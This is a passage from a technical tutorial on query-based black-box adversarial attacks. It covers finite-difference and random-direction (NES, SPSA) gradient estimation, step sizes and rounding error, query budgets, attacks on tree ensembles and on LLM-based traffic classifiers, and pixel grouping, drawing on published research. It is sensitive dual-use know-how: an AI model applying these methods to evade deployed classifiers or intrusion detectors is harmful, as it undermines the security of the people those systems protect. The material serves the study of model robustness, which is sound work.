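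The central formula can underestimate the slope for pixels at the edge of their range. Most of an MNIST image is black, with pixel values of exactly 0, so $x_i - h$ is not a valid value for those pixels. If the service clips it to 0, the formula divides a one-sided change by $2h$ and gives half the slope. The sign is still correct, but an attacker who needs the size of the slope should use a one-sided difference for such pixels.

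### The number of queries

A forward estimate of the whole gradient takes $d + 1$ queries, because all coordinates share the query at $x$. A central estimate takes $2d$:

| Input | $d$ | Forward | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 785 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 |
| Colour image, 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12,289 | 24,576 |
| Inception v3 input | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

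An iterated attack needs this many queries in every round. With central differences, the settings that Bhagoji and colleagues used require 62,720 queries per image on MNIST (40 rounds) and 61,440 on CIFAR-10 (10 rounds). A hundred rounds against Inception v3 would take more than 53 million. Chen and colleagues put one evaluation of that network at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor, so even one gradient would take at least an hour and a half if the attacker sent the queries one at a time.

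ZOO picks coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with central differences and updates those coordinates immediately, without waiting for the full gradient. Each coordinate takes two queries, and Chen and colleagues handled 128 at a time, so each update took 256 queries. The attack makes progress much sooner this way, but the total number of queries can still be large. Bhagoji and colleagues counted about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10. Some of those queries are due to a harder task, since ZOO searches for a small perturbation and doesn't stop at the first one within a fixed limit. For targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that earlier methods, including coordinate-wise estimation, take on the order of millions of queries.

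A central difference also gives the curvature almost for free. One extra query at $x$, which serves all coordinates, is enough for the estimate

$$S'' \approx \frac{S(x + h u_i) - 2S(x) + S(x - h u_i)}{h^2}.$$

Chen and colleagues used the curvature estimate in a version of ZOO based on Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move. In their experiments, this version was slower than one using ADAM, a common optimiser that needs only slopes.

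Coordinate axes have no special advantage. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that forward differences along any $d$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors have the same error bound. It also notes that no deterministic method of this kind can guarantee an accurate gradient in general with fewer than $d$ directions. Estimators that use fewer directions therefore have to accept a rougher estimate or exploit some regularity in the gradient.

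### Choosing the step

Shrinking $h$ reduces the Taylor errors but magnifies the errors in the measured scores, which include at least rounding error, because the score difference is divided by $h$.

Suppose each measured value of $S$ is wrong by at most $e$. (If each class score is wrong by at most $e/2$, this holds.) In the worst case one value is too high by $e$ and the other too low by $e$, so their difference is wrong by $2e$. The forward formula divides this by $h$ and the central formula by $2h$. If $M_2$ and $M_3$ are upper bounds on the sizes of the second and third derivatives, the total errors are at most

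$$\text{forward: } \frac{M_2 h}{2} + \frac{2e}{h}, \qquad \text{central: } \frac{M_3 h^2}{6} + \frac{e}{h}.$$

In each expression one term grows with $h$ and the other shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives, for the forward difference, $M_2/2 = 2e/h^2$, and for the central difference, $M_3 h/3 = e/h^2$. Hence

$$h_{\text{forward}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{e}{M_2}}, \qquad h_{\text{central}} = \left(\frac{3e}{M_3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

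With these step sizes, the error bounds are $2\sqrt{e M_2}$ for forward differences and $\tfrac12 (9 M_3 e^2)^{1/3}$ for central differences. Berahas and colleagues derive the same steps for the full gradient, whose L2 error bound is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. A summary table in their paper gives the constant in the central-difference step as 6, where the derivation gives 3. Using 6 makes the two error terms equal instead of minimising their sum, which raises the bound by only about 6%.

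The order of magnitude does matter. Numbers between 8 and 16 in the 32-bit format are about $10^{-6}$ apart, so rounding can shift a logit in that range by about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the difference of two such logits by about $10^{-6}$. With $e = 10^{-6}$ and, for illustration, $M_2 = M_3 = 1$, the best forward step is 0.002 and the best central step about 0.014. The error bounds at other steps are:

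| $h$ | Forward | Central |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At small steps, rounding error dominates, and the central formula's only advantage is that it halves this error. These are worst cases, and real rounding errors are often smaller. But a deep network accumulates rounding errors in every layer, so $e$ can also be larger than the error from rounding the final logits alone.

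An attacker who needs only the signs of the slopes can compare the slopes with these error bounds, because a sign is certainly right when the slope is larger in magnitude than its bound. Suppose a sign step of 0.3 raises $S$ by 10 on an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. The average slope is then about $10/(0.3 \times 784) \approx 0.04$. By the table, a central difference with $h = 0.0001$ would get the sign of such a slope right, but one with $h = 0.00001$ might not. Signs are harder to get right on larger images, because the same total gain is spread over more pixels and each slope is smaller.

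Rounding affects curvature estimates much more, because the error is divided by $h^2$. With $e = 10^{-6}$ and $h = 0.0001$, the estimated second derivative could be wrong by as much as 400. This may be one reason the Newton version of ZOO did worse, although Chen and colleagues don't test that explanation.

### Steps that worked in practice

Chen and colleagues set $h = 0.0001$ in all their experiments. In the example above, that step is more than a hundred times smaller than the best central step and gives an error bound about a hundred times higher. They acknowledged the concern about numerical accuracy but argued that a successful attack rarely needs an accurate gradient, citing FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

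Bhagoji and colleagues tested different step sizes on MNIST, using the logit difference as the objective. Attack success was about the same for $h$ between 0.01 and 0.0001 but fell at smaller steps. They attributed the drop to the tiny differences between the logits. The decline begins at roughly the step size given by the MNIST calculation above, though that calculation uses assumed values.

Cross-entropy was more sensitive to the step size and worked best on MNIST at $h = 1.0$. The effect of a larger step is less likely to be lost when a probability close to 1 is rounded. But MNIST pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, so a central difference with $h = 1.0$ uses values as low as −1 and as high as 2, outside the valid range. It measures the average slope over an interval wider than that range, which may differ greatly from the slope at $x$. On the CIFAR-10 scale of 0 to 255, a step of 1.0 is a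 single intensity level.

File formats can force a larger step than the formulas recommend. Neighbouring values in an 8-bit image are $1/255 \approx 0.004$ apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.0001 is rounded away when the attacker saves the file, and the smallest usable step is about 0.004. The larger step does little harm to a central difference, whose error bound in the example above is about 0.0003 at that step.

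The choice between forward and central differences matters much more when each trial changes all pixels at once. Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the least likely class as the target and a budget of one million queries. The directions were random vectors of plus and minus ones, as in SPSA:

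| $h$ | Central: success | Central: median queries | Forward: success | Forward: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

Changing every pixel of a 299 by 299 colour image by $h$ moves the input about 518 times as far, in L2 distance, as changing a single coordinate by $h$. Curvature can distort a forward difference much more over that distance, while a central difference cancels the second-order term. At the smallest step the distortion nearly vanished, and the forward attack needed about half as many queries as the central one. A forward difference is therefore a reasonable choice for an attacker who can first tune $h$ on a similar model, but a central difference is safer otherwise.

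### Kinks

The error formulas assume that $S$ has bounded second or third derivatives. Many networks violate this assumption because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. When the other layers are linear, the logits are piecewise linear functions of the input, and so is $S$, whether the attacker computes it from logits or from log-probabilities. The slope of $S$ is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders between regions and where the highest-scoring rival class changes.

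Within one linear region, a finite difference has no Taylor error, so any step works if it changes the score by more than the rounding error. This may explain why a wide range of step sizes worked on MNIST, where the networks used ReLUs.

Suppose the slope changes by $J$ at a distance $c$ from $x$, and a trial step $h$ in that direction is longer than $c$. The forward difference is then wrong by $J(h - c)/h$ and the central difference by half as much. For $J = 4$, $c = 0.002$ and $h = 0.01$, the errors are 3.2 and 1.6. If $h$ is smaller than $c$, both errors are zero.

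If $x$ lies exactly on the kink, the central difference returns the average of the slopes on the two sides, however small $h$ is. A forward difference returns the slope on the side it tests, which is correct only if the attacker moves in that direction. Inputs rarely lie exactly on a kink by chance, but an attack that climbs towards a ridge, where two rival classes have equal scores, can end up close to one.

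### Tree ensembles and other models with flat regions

Random forests average the outputs of many decision trees, and gradient-boosted trees add them. Each tree compares individual input features with fixed thresholds and returns a constant determined by the results. The combined score is therefore constant inside box-shaped regions and jumps at their edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

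A model with a single feature might have $S = -1$ below 0.52 and $S = +1$ above it. At $x = 0.5$, a forward difference with $h = 0.001$ returns zero, although a change of just over 0.02 would flip the prediction. With $h = 0.05$ it returns $2/0.05 = 40$, which is meaningless as a slope at $x$, but the attacker can use its sign to choose which way to change $x$. The smaller step fails because $S$ is constant near $x$, which is also why PGD fails against defences that make the score piecewise constant.

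The formula for the best step still offers some guidance, because Berahas and colleagues allow the measured function to be jagged as long as it stays within $e$ of a smooth one. A fine staircase with jumps of 0.02 stays within about 0.01 of a smooth curve through its steps. With $e = 0.01$ and $M_2 = M_3 = 1$, the best forward step is 0.2 and the best central step is about 0.31. For features scaled from 0 to 1, these steps are a fifth to a third of the range, far larger than the step of 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues used on neural networks.

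Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, nevertheless uses forward differences with $h = 0.001$ on XGBoost, an implementation of boosted trees. Li trains the tree model as a substitute, attacks it with 20 rounds of PGD and submits the resulting examples to other classifiers, including seven language models that read a text description of the traffic. The attack may change only the features that a sender controls, so it needs few queries to the substitute. With 20 such features, it takes $20 \times (20 + 1) = 420$.

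Li gives no rule for slopes of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a feature with no threshold in the next 0.001 of its range doesn't move in that round. If no feature has a threshold that close, the input never moves and the attack submits its random starting point, so the finite differences contribute nothing. That point is within the perturbation limit and may already lie across some thresholds.

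Li compared the attack guided by the XGBoost tree model with random changes, using one language model and two datasets at $\epsilon = 0.15$. With the traffic described in the format used in the main experiments, the guided attack succeeded 60.7% of the time on one dataset and 12.6% on the other, compared with 45.2% and 8.9% for random changes. The tree model therefore did provide useful information, although random changes achieved more than two thirds of the guided attack's success. When Li put the same data into JSON instead, random changes did as well as the guided attack or better.

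Results on LightGBM, another tree ensemble, also suggest that the step was too small. Li ran a second attack on the XGBoost substitute, this time estimating the gradient by shifting all features at once by random amounts of typical size 0.01. These shifts are ten times larger than the coordinate-wise step and involve every feature, so they cross thresholds more often. Averaged over perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.50, examples from this attack fooled LightGBM more often than those from the coordinate-wise attack on all five datasets, with success rates of 21% to 63% compared with 8% to 48%. The two attacks differ in more than step size, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Rerunning the coordinate-wise attack with $h = 0.1$ would be a simple test.

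Li describes the method as standard for models without gradients and cites ZOO. Chen and colleagues wrote that ZOO could in principle attack other kinds of classifier, but they tested it only on neural networks. Sirait and Triwinarko, in *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, ran ZOO on a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect network intrusions, using 1,000 correctly classified samples for each. It never succeeded, which they attribute to the flat regions. They don't list the value of $h$, and they allowed only 30 iterations with a small learning rate, so the settings may also have contributed.

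A finite-difference attack that returns only zeros has not tested the model, so this result is weak evidence of robustness, although Sirait and Triwinarko describe it as strong resistance to ZOO. A genetic attack, which mutates and recombines candidate inputs without estimating a slope, succeeded on every sample against the same kind of XGBoost model. Against the random forest, its success rate was 0% or 99.9%, depending on the feature encoding.

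Attacks designed for trees usually don't use slopes of the score. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, represent an input by the leaf, or end point, it reaches in each tree. Their attack repeatedly changes one leaf in this combination to find a misclassified region closer to the original input. This requires knowledge of the trees, which a query attacker lacks. The OPT attack, one of those tested in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023), needs only predicted labels. It replaces the score with the distance from the input to the decision boundary as a function of direction. That distance can vary continuously even when the score changes only in steps, so finite differences can again give useful slopes.

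## Estimating the gradient from random directions

Coordinate-wise estimation needs at least one query for each of the input's $d$ numbers to produce a full gradient. An attacker with too few queries for that can change all the coordinates at once, in a random direction $u$, and measure how fast $S$ rises along it. Each slope contains a little information about every coordinate. Averaging over several directions gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient, and the attacker can stop after any number of directions.

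### The estimator

The attacker draws $q$ random directions, measures the slope of $S$ along each, multiplies each direction by its slope and takes the average. The slopes can come from one-sided differences or from pairs of opposite changes:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + h u_i) - S(x)}{h}\, u_i, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + h u_i) - S(x - h u_i)}{2h}\, u_i.$$

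The one-sided version takes $q + 1$ queries, because all directions share the query at $x$, and the paired version takes $2q$.

If $S$ is linear near $x$ with gradient $g$, the slope along $u$ is $g \cdot u$ and each term of the average is $(g \cdot u)\,u$. A direction that leads uphill keeps its sign, and one that leads downhill is reversed. The inner product of the term with $g$ is $(g \cdot u)^2$, which is never negative, so no term points downhill. Coordinate $j$ of the term is

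$$g_j u_j^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k u_k u_j.$$

When the entries of $u$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the first part averages to $g_j$ and the sum averages to zero. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but in any single term the other $d - 1$ coordinates add noise to coordinate $j$.

The function from the coordinate-wise example, $S(x_1, x_2) = -1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1^3$, has the gradient $(2.75, -3)$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Suppose the attacker uses pairs with $h = 0.1$ and draws the directions $(0.8, -0.5)$ and $(-0.3, -1.2)$:

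| $u$ | $x + hu$ | $S$ | $x - hu$ | $S$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.5) | (0.58, 0.45) | −0.995 | (0.42, 0.55) | −1.736 | 3.705 |
| (−0.3, −1.2) | (0.47, 0.38) | −1.096 | (0.53, 0.62) | −1.651 | 2.775 |

The two terms are $3.705 \times (0.8, -0.5) = (2.96, -1.85)$ and $2.775 \times (-0.3, -1.2) = (-0.83, -3.33)$. Their average is $(1.07, -2.59)$. Both components have the correct sign, so a sign step reaches the same point as it would with the exact gradient. However, the direction is off by about 20 degrees, compared with 0.1 degrees for the estimate from four coordinate-wise queries.

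Nearly all of this error comes from the averaging, since the two slopes are accurate. The attacker could instead solve $u_1 \cdot \hat g = 3.705$ and $u_2 \cdot \hat g = 2.775$ for the vector $\hat g$ that reproduces both slopes, which gives $(2.756, -3.001)$. Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues (2019) favour this method, called linear interpolation, in *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*. It needs as many independent directions as there are coordinates, so the attacker cannot stop early.

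### One formula under several names

Several methods use this estimator and differ mainly in how they draw $u$. Natural evolution strategies (NES), used in the 2018 paper *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draws every entry from a Gaussian distribution. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) dates to James Spall's 1992 work, and Uesato and colleagues later used it to test defences. Its entries are usually +1 or −1 with equal probability. Hutchison notes in *On an Efficient Distribution of Perturbations for Simulation Optimization* that one SPSA estimate takes two function evaluations regardless of the dimension. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny's random gradient-free method also uses Gaussian directions, but draws only one per step and takes short steps to average out the noise.

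The distributions need different multipliers to make the estimate equal the gradient on average:

| Distribution of $u$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian entries with variance 1 | 1 |
| Entries +1 or −1 | 1 |
| Entries uniform between −1 and 1 | 3 |
| Uniform on the sphere of radius 1 | $d$ |

An attacker who normalises the estimate or keeps only its signs can ignore the multiplier. The choice of distribution also mattered little in Hayes's experiments. With paired differences and $h = 0.01$, the median number of queries was between 13,719 and 14,815 for the first three distributions in the table, and all three attacks succeeded on every image.

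### What the smoothing width changes

With Gaussian directions and a finite $h$, the estimator's average is the gradient of a blurred version of $S$:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[S(x + hu)], \qquad \nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\,[S(x + hu)\,u].$$

$F(x)$ is the mean score over inputs drawn from a Gaussian centred on $x$ with standard deviation $h$. The second formula follows from differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to its centre, which produces the factor $u/h$.

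That formula doesn't contain $S(x)$. Subtracting it doesn't change the estimate on average, because $u$ has mean zero, but it removes a lot of noise. In the example, $S(x) = -1.375$, so at $h = 0.001$ every term would include about $-1375\,u$ without the subtraction, while the slopes are around 3. Berahas and colleagues point out that without the subtraction, the variance grows without limit as $h$ shrinks.

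Using pairs removes the noise from curvature that made one-sided SPSA nearly always fail at the largest step Hayes tried. In the one-sided version, this noise averages out only over many draws. Pairs don't reduce the difference between $\nabla F$ and $\nabla S$, because both versions have the same average, $\nabla F(x)$.

A Gaussian direction in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the queries lie about $h\sqrt{d}$ from $x$. The bounds of Berahas and colleagues take this distance into account. Suppose the measured score stays within $e$ of a smooth function whose gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance. The gradient of the blurred score then differs from that function's gradient by at most

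$$\sqrt{d}\,L h + \frac{\sqrt{d}\,e}{h}.$$

For directions on the unit sphere, the bound is $Lh + de/h$. This is equivalent to the bound for Gaussian directions, because a sphere step of $h$ covers the same distance as a Gaussian step of $h/\sqrt{d}$.

Smoothing also gives a gradient to functions that lack one. In their 2019 paper, Berahas and colleagues consider a function that may have kinks but whose slope never exceeds some $K$. The smoothed function stays within $K h \sqrt{d}$ of the original, and its gradient changes by at most $K\sqrt{d}/h$ per unit of distance. A larger $h$ therefore keeps the gradient useful over longer steps, but the smoothed function may be further from $S$.

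The effect is clearest when the score is a staircase. In the earlier one-feature model, $S$ jumps from −1 to +1 at 0.52 and has zero slope at $x = 0.5$. With $h = 0.05$, the blurred score has a slope of about 14.7 there, because roughly a third of the cloud lies beyond the threshold. With $h = 0.001$, the threshold is 20 standard deviations away, so the blurred score's slope is effectively zero.

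### How accurate the estimate is

For a locally linear $S$, the accuracy depends only on $d$ and $q$. Gaussian directions have no preferred orientation, so it is enough to consider a gradient of length $G$ that points along the first axis. Each term of the average is then $G u_1 u$, where $u_1$ now stands for the first entry of $u$:

- The first coordinate of the estimate is the average of $q$ copies of $G u_1^2$. It has mean $G$ and variance $2G^2/q$.
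- Each of the other $d - 1$ coordinates is the average of $q$ copies of $G u_1 u_j$. It has mean 0 and variance $G^2/q$.

Adding the squared mean and all the variances gives the expected squared length of the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|_2^2 = G^2\left(1 + \frac{2}{q} + \frac{d-1}{q}\right) = G^2\,\frac{d+q+1}{q}.$$

The cosine similarity is the part along the gradient divided by the total length, which is about

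$$\frac{G}{G\sqrt{(d+q+1)/q}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{d+q+1}}.$$

This formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. It is about 25% too high for a single direction but accurate for dozens or more. With $d = 268{,}203$ and $q = 100$, it gives a cosine of 0.019, and the actual cosine typically varies by 0.001 between estimates. An estimate with this cosine is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of 88.9 degrees.

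If the entries are +1 and −1, $u_j^2$ does not vary, so $d + q + 1$ becomes $d + q - 1$. Directions on the sphere give the same result. For an image the difference is negligible, which fits Hayes's finding that the choice of distribution hardly matters.

Perpendicular directions of length 1 do better when $q$ is large. The sum of $(g \cdot u_i)\,u_i$ is then the projection of $g$ onto the space that the directions span, so the squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in this space. The shares of $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the attacker orients the directions at random, each has an average share of $1/d$, and the mean squared cosine for $q$ of them is exactly $q/d$. For an input the size of Inception v3's, the two kinds of direction compare as follows:

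| Directions $q$ | Cosine, Gaussian | Cosine, perpendicular (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 100,000 | 0.521 | 0.611 |
| 268,203 | 0.707 | 1.000 |

The cosine grows with the square root of $q$ at first, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions. When $q$ is small, making the directions perpendicular gains almost nothing, because random directions in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. When $q$ is large, the Gaussian estimate wastes measurements because the directions overlap and the average doesn't correct for this. A cosine of 0.9 would take about 1.14 million Gaussian directions but only about 217,000 perpendicular ones.

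### Why it resembles least squares

With fewer slopes than coordinates, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. Minimum-norm least squares chooses the shortest of them. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the directions, scaled so that their average squared length is 1, and let $y = Ag$ be the vector of measured slopes. The two estimates are, up to scale,

$$\hat g_{\text{random}} = A^T y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{least squares}} = A^T (A A^T)^{-1} y.$$

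The matrix $AA^T$ contains the pairwise inner products of the directions. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, this matrix is close to the identity, so leaving it out makes little difference.

Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem about NES. With probability at least $1 - p$, the inner product of the least-squares estimate with the gradient exceeds that of the NES estimate by at most a constant times

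$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}\,\log^3\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)}\;\|g\|_2^2.$$

The bound goes to zero as $d$ grows, but it is too loose to be informative for real images. For $q = 100$ and $d = 300{,}000$, Ilyas and colleagues evaluate it as $1.25\,\|g\|_2^2$, although the difference it bounds can never exceed $\|g\|_2^2$ and each inner product averages only about $0.0003\,\|g\|_2^2$. The cosine formulas are better evidence that the two estimates are close. The minimum-norm least-squares estimate is a projection of the gradient, so its root-mean-square cosine with the gradient is $\sqrt{q/d}$. When $q = 100$ and $d = 268{,}203$, this is only 0.02% above the value for the averaged estimate.

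Ilyas and colleagues call the estimator optimal in a natural sense, based on two results about least squares. When there are as many slopes as coordinates, and the slopes contain independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. When there are far fewer slopes than coordinates, the minimum-norm solution has the lowest variance among estimators that reproduce every measurement exactly. Both results take the directions as given and treat $S$ as linear, with no error from curvature or kinks. They also assume no prior knowledge of the gradient.

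If the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere, there is a limit on every method that measures $q$ slopes of a linear $S$. After the attacker has measured the slopes along $k$ perpendicular directions, the rest of the gradient is still equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining $d - k$ dimensions. Any new direction in those dimensions captures on average $1/(d-k)$ of the squared length that remains. After $q$ slopes, the average captured share is therefore at most $q/d$, even if the attacker uses the earlier answers to choose each direction. For 100 slopes on Inception v3, an attacker with no prior knowledge can achieve a root-mean-square cosine of at most 0.019. Ilyas and colleagues stress that the gradients of image classifiers are partly predictable, so attacks that use this could need fewer queries.

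### The dispute over random directions

Researchers in derivative-free optimisation have questioned whether random directions are worth using. Berahas and colleagues judge a gradient estimate $\hat g$ by its relative error, $\|\hat g - g\|_2 / \|g\|_2$. They want this error to be below $\theta = 1/2$ with sufficiently high probability, because a standard search method is then guaranteed to converge. An error below 1/2 implies that the cosine between $\hat g$ and $g$ is above about 0.87.

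With accurate scores, $d$ coordinate-wise slopes meet this standard. For Gaussian directions the derivation above gives a root-mean-square relative error of $\sqrt{(d+1)/q}$, so even reaching 1/2 on that measure takes about $4d$ directions. Berahas and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear functions. To keep the error below $\theta$ with a probability above $1 - \delta$, for $\delta$ below 1/4, the averaged one-sided estimate needs

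$$q > \frac{(1 - 2\sqrt{\delta})\,(d + 1)}{\theta^2}.$$

For $\theta = 1/2$ and a probability of 99%, the bound gives about 858,000 directions for Inception v3. They consider the bound weak, and their simulations support this. With 32 coordinates and 128 directions, the error was below 1/2 only about half the time.

They also compared the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. With $h = 10^{-5}$ and no noise, forward differences along the coordinates met the standard at 95% of the points. One-sided Gaussian estimates met it at 50% with $4d$ directions and at 84% with $8d$. When the function values contained errors of up to 0.0001 and each method used the best step tested for it, forward differences met the standard at 59% of the points and the Gaussian estimate with $8d$ directions at 63%, but the Gaussian estimate used about eight times as many function values.

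The 2019 paper separates the effect of random directions from that of averaging. On the same family of test functions, with $d$ directions, $h = 10^{-5}$ and no noise, averaging over Gaussian directions gave a geometric mean relative error of about 1.25. Solving the linear equations with Gaussian directions instead reduced it to 0.008, and random perpendicular directions gave 0.002. An attacker with enough queries to measure $d$ slopes can therefore choose the directions at random without much loss of accuracy, provided that the estimate corrects for their overlap.

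In *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation: To Randomize or Not?*, Scheinberg (2022) argues that randomised schemes have no clear advantage inside an optimisation method, and that theory and practice suggest they are generally worse for optimisation. She asks whether they are clearly better in any particular setting.

An attacker can take a step after a few queries instead of 268,204, but a rough gradient estimate justifies only a short step. If the gradient of $S$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a step of length $t$ in a direction whose cosine with the gradient is $c$ raises $S$ by at least $cGt - Lt^2/2$. This bound is largest at $t = cG/L$, where it equals $c^2 G^2/(2L)$. Since $c^2 = q/d$ on average, the average guaranteed gain is proportional to $q$, the number of slopes measured. A thousand steps with 268 perpendicular directions each therefore gain about as much as one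 step with the full gradient, for about the same number of queries.

Berahas and colleagues likewise note that Nesterov and Spokoiny's method needs only two function values per step, but its steps must be about $d$ times shorter, so it needs about $d$ times as many steps. In 2015, John Duchi and colleagues proved other convergence rates for convex problems with random function values. According to Berahas and colleagues, these rates grow more slowly with the dimension but depend less favourably on the number of iterations. The contrastive score of a deep network is not convex, so neither set of rates applies to it directly.

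Unlike the general problem, an attack can end as soon as $S$ is positive, which may happen long before the attacker could have measured a full gradient. In the 2018 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, NES with 100 samples per step and a limit of 10,000 queries fooled Inception v3 on 77.8% of images under an L-infinity constraint. The successful attacks took 1,735 queries on average, less than 1% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate.

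An attacker using coordinate directions could also stop early, measuring 100 randomly chosen pixels and changing only those. Under an L2 limit, this should work about as well on average as using random Gaussian directions, because the mean squared cosine is again $q/d$. Under an L-infinity limit, dense directions, which involve every pixel, have a large advantage. If all gradient entries have magnitude $m$, changing $q$ pixels by $\epsilon$ with the right signs gains $\epsilon m q$. The signs of a Gaussian estimate are only slightly better than chance, but the attacker applies them to every pixel, so the expected gain is about $0.8\,\epsilon m \sqrt{qd}$ when $q$ is far below $d$. For $q = 100$ on Inception v3, this is roughly 40 times the gain from changing only the measured pixels. This is one answer to Scheinberg's question, although a fixed set of dense directions could have the same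 advantage.

Dense directions also change the score more. If every pixel moves by about $h$, $S$ typically changes about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as when one average pixel moves by $h$. The larger change is easier to distinguish from rounding error, although curvature also has a larger effect.

On small images with a large query budget, coordinate directions can be a better choice than random ones. Ma and colleagues used 8,192 samples per iteration in their SPSA attacks on CIFAR-10. For a locally linear $S$, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.76 if a sample means one query, or 0.85 if it means a pair. A central difference along each of the 3,072 coordinates would take 6,144 queries and give a nearly exact gradient if the scores are accurate and the step is well chosen.

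## Saving queries by using the structure of the gradient

The limit on random directions, a mean squared cosine of at most $q/d$ after $q$ measurements, holds only when the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere. The gradients of image classifiers are more predictable. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and the gradient changes little from one attack step to the next. An attacker who knows this can choose directions that capture more of the gradient than random ones do.

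Suppose the attacker measures only directions inside a subspace of $m$ dimensions, such as the perturbations that change all pixels in a 6 by 6 tile by the same amount. Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in this subspace. If the $q$ directions are perpendicular and randomly oriented within it, they capture $q/m$ of that share on average:

$$\text{mean squared cosine} = \rho\,\frac{q}{m}.$$

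This is larger than $q/d$ by a factor of $\rho d/m$. For an input the size of Inception v3's, 6 by 6 tiles leave about 7,500 dimensions. If $\rho$ were 0.25, then 100 measurements would give a cosine of about 0.058 instead of 0.019. Reaching 0.058 without the tiles would take nine times as many queries. But the cosine can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, here 0.5, however many directions the attacker measures. And if $\rho$ is below $m/d$, here 2.8%, the subspace is worse than random directions.

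### Random groups of pixels

Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the cost of their coordinate-wise attack by measuring several coordinates together:

1. Divide the $d$ coordinates at random into groups of $k$. The last group may be smaller.
2. For each group, let $v$ have a 1 for every member and zeros elsewhere. Query $x + hv$ and $x - hv$.
3. Assign every member the same slope, $\dfrac{S(x+hv) - S(x-hv)}{2hk}$.

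Dividing by $k$ makes the fraction the average of the members' slopes rather than their sum. A member whose slope has the opposite sign to the average moves the wrong way. For the gradient $(3, -1, 2, -5)$ and the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the averages are 1 and −1.5. The second and third coordinates therefore get the wrong sign, and a sign step raises $S$ by $5\epsilon$ instead of the $11\epsilon$ possible with every sign correct. To first order, each group raises $S$ by $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its summed slopes, so no group can lower $S$.

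Random grouping does not use the gradient's structure. The group vectors are perpendicular, and when positive and negative slopes balance, they capture about $1/k$ of the gradient's squared length, as any $d/k$ random perpendicular directions would. If the slopes have equal magnitudes and independent signs, groups of 8 keep about 27% of the full gain of a sign step while using an eighth of the queries.

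On MNIST Model A, the success rate of the one-step untargeted attack fell from 93% to 63% as the group size rose from 1 to 7, according to Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in the *Supplementary material* to their paper. They describe groups of 7 as needing 112 queries instead of 784, but these numbers count groups. With two queries per group, the attack needs 224 instead of 1,568. The paper's general formula, $d/k$ rounded up, also counts groups, whereas its results tables count queries:

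| Untargeted attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: queries | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every coordinate | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| One step, groups of 8 | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Iterated, every coordinate | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Iterated, groups of 8 | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| SPSA | 96.7% | 8,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |

The MNIST figure for iterated groups is rounded up from $98 \times 2 \times 40 = 7{,}840$. The CIFAR-10 figure is exactly $384 \times 2 \times 10$. Iterating recovers most of what grouping loses, probably because a pixel that moves the wrong way in one round can move back in a later one.

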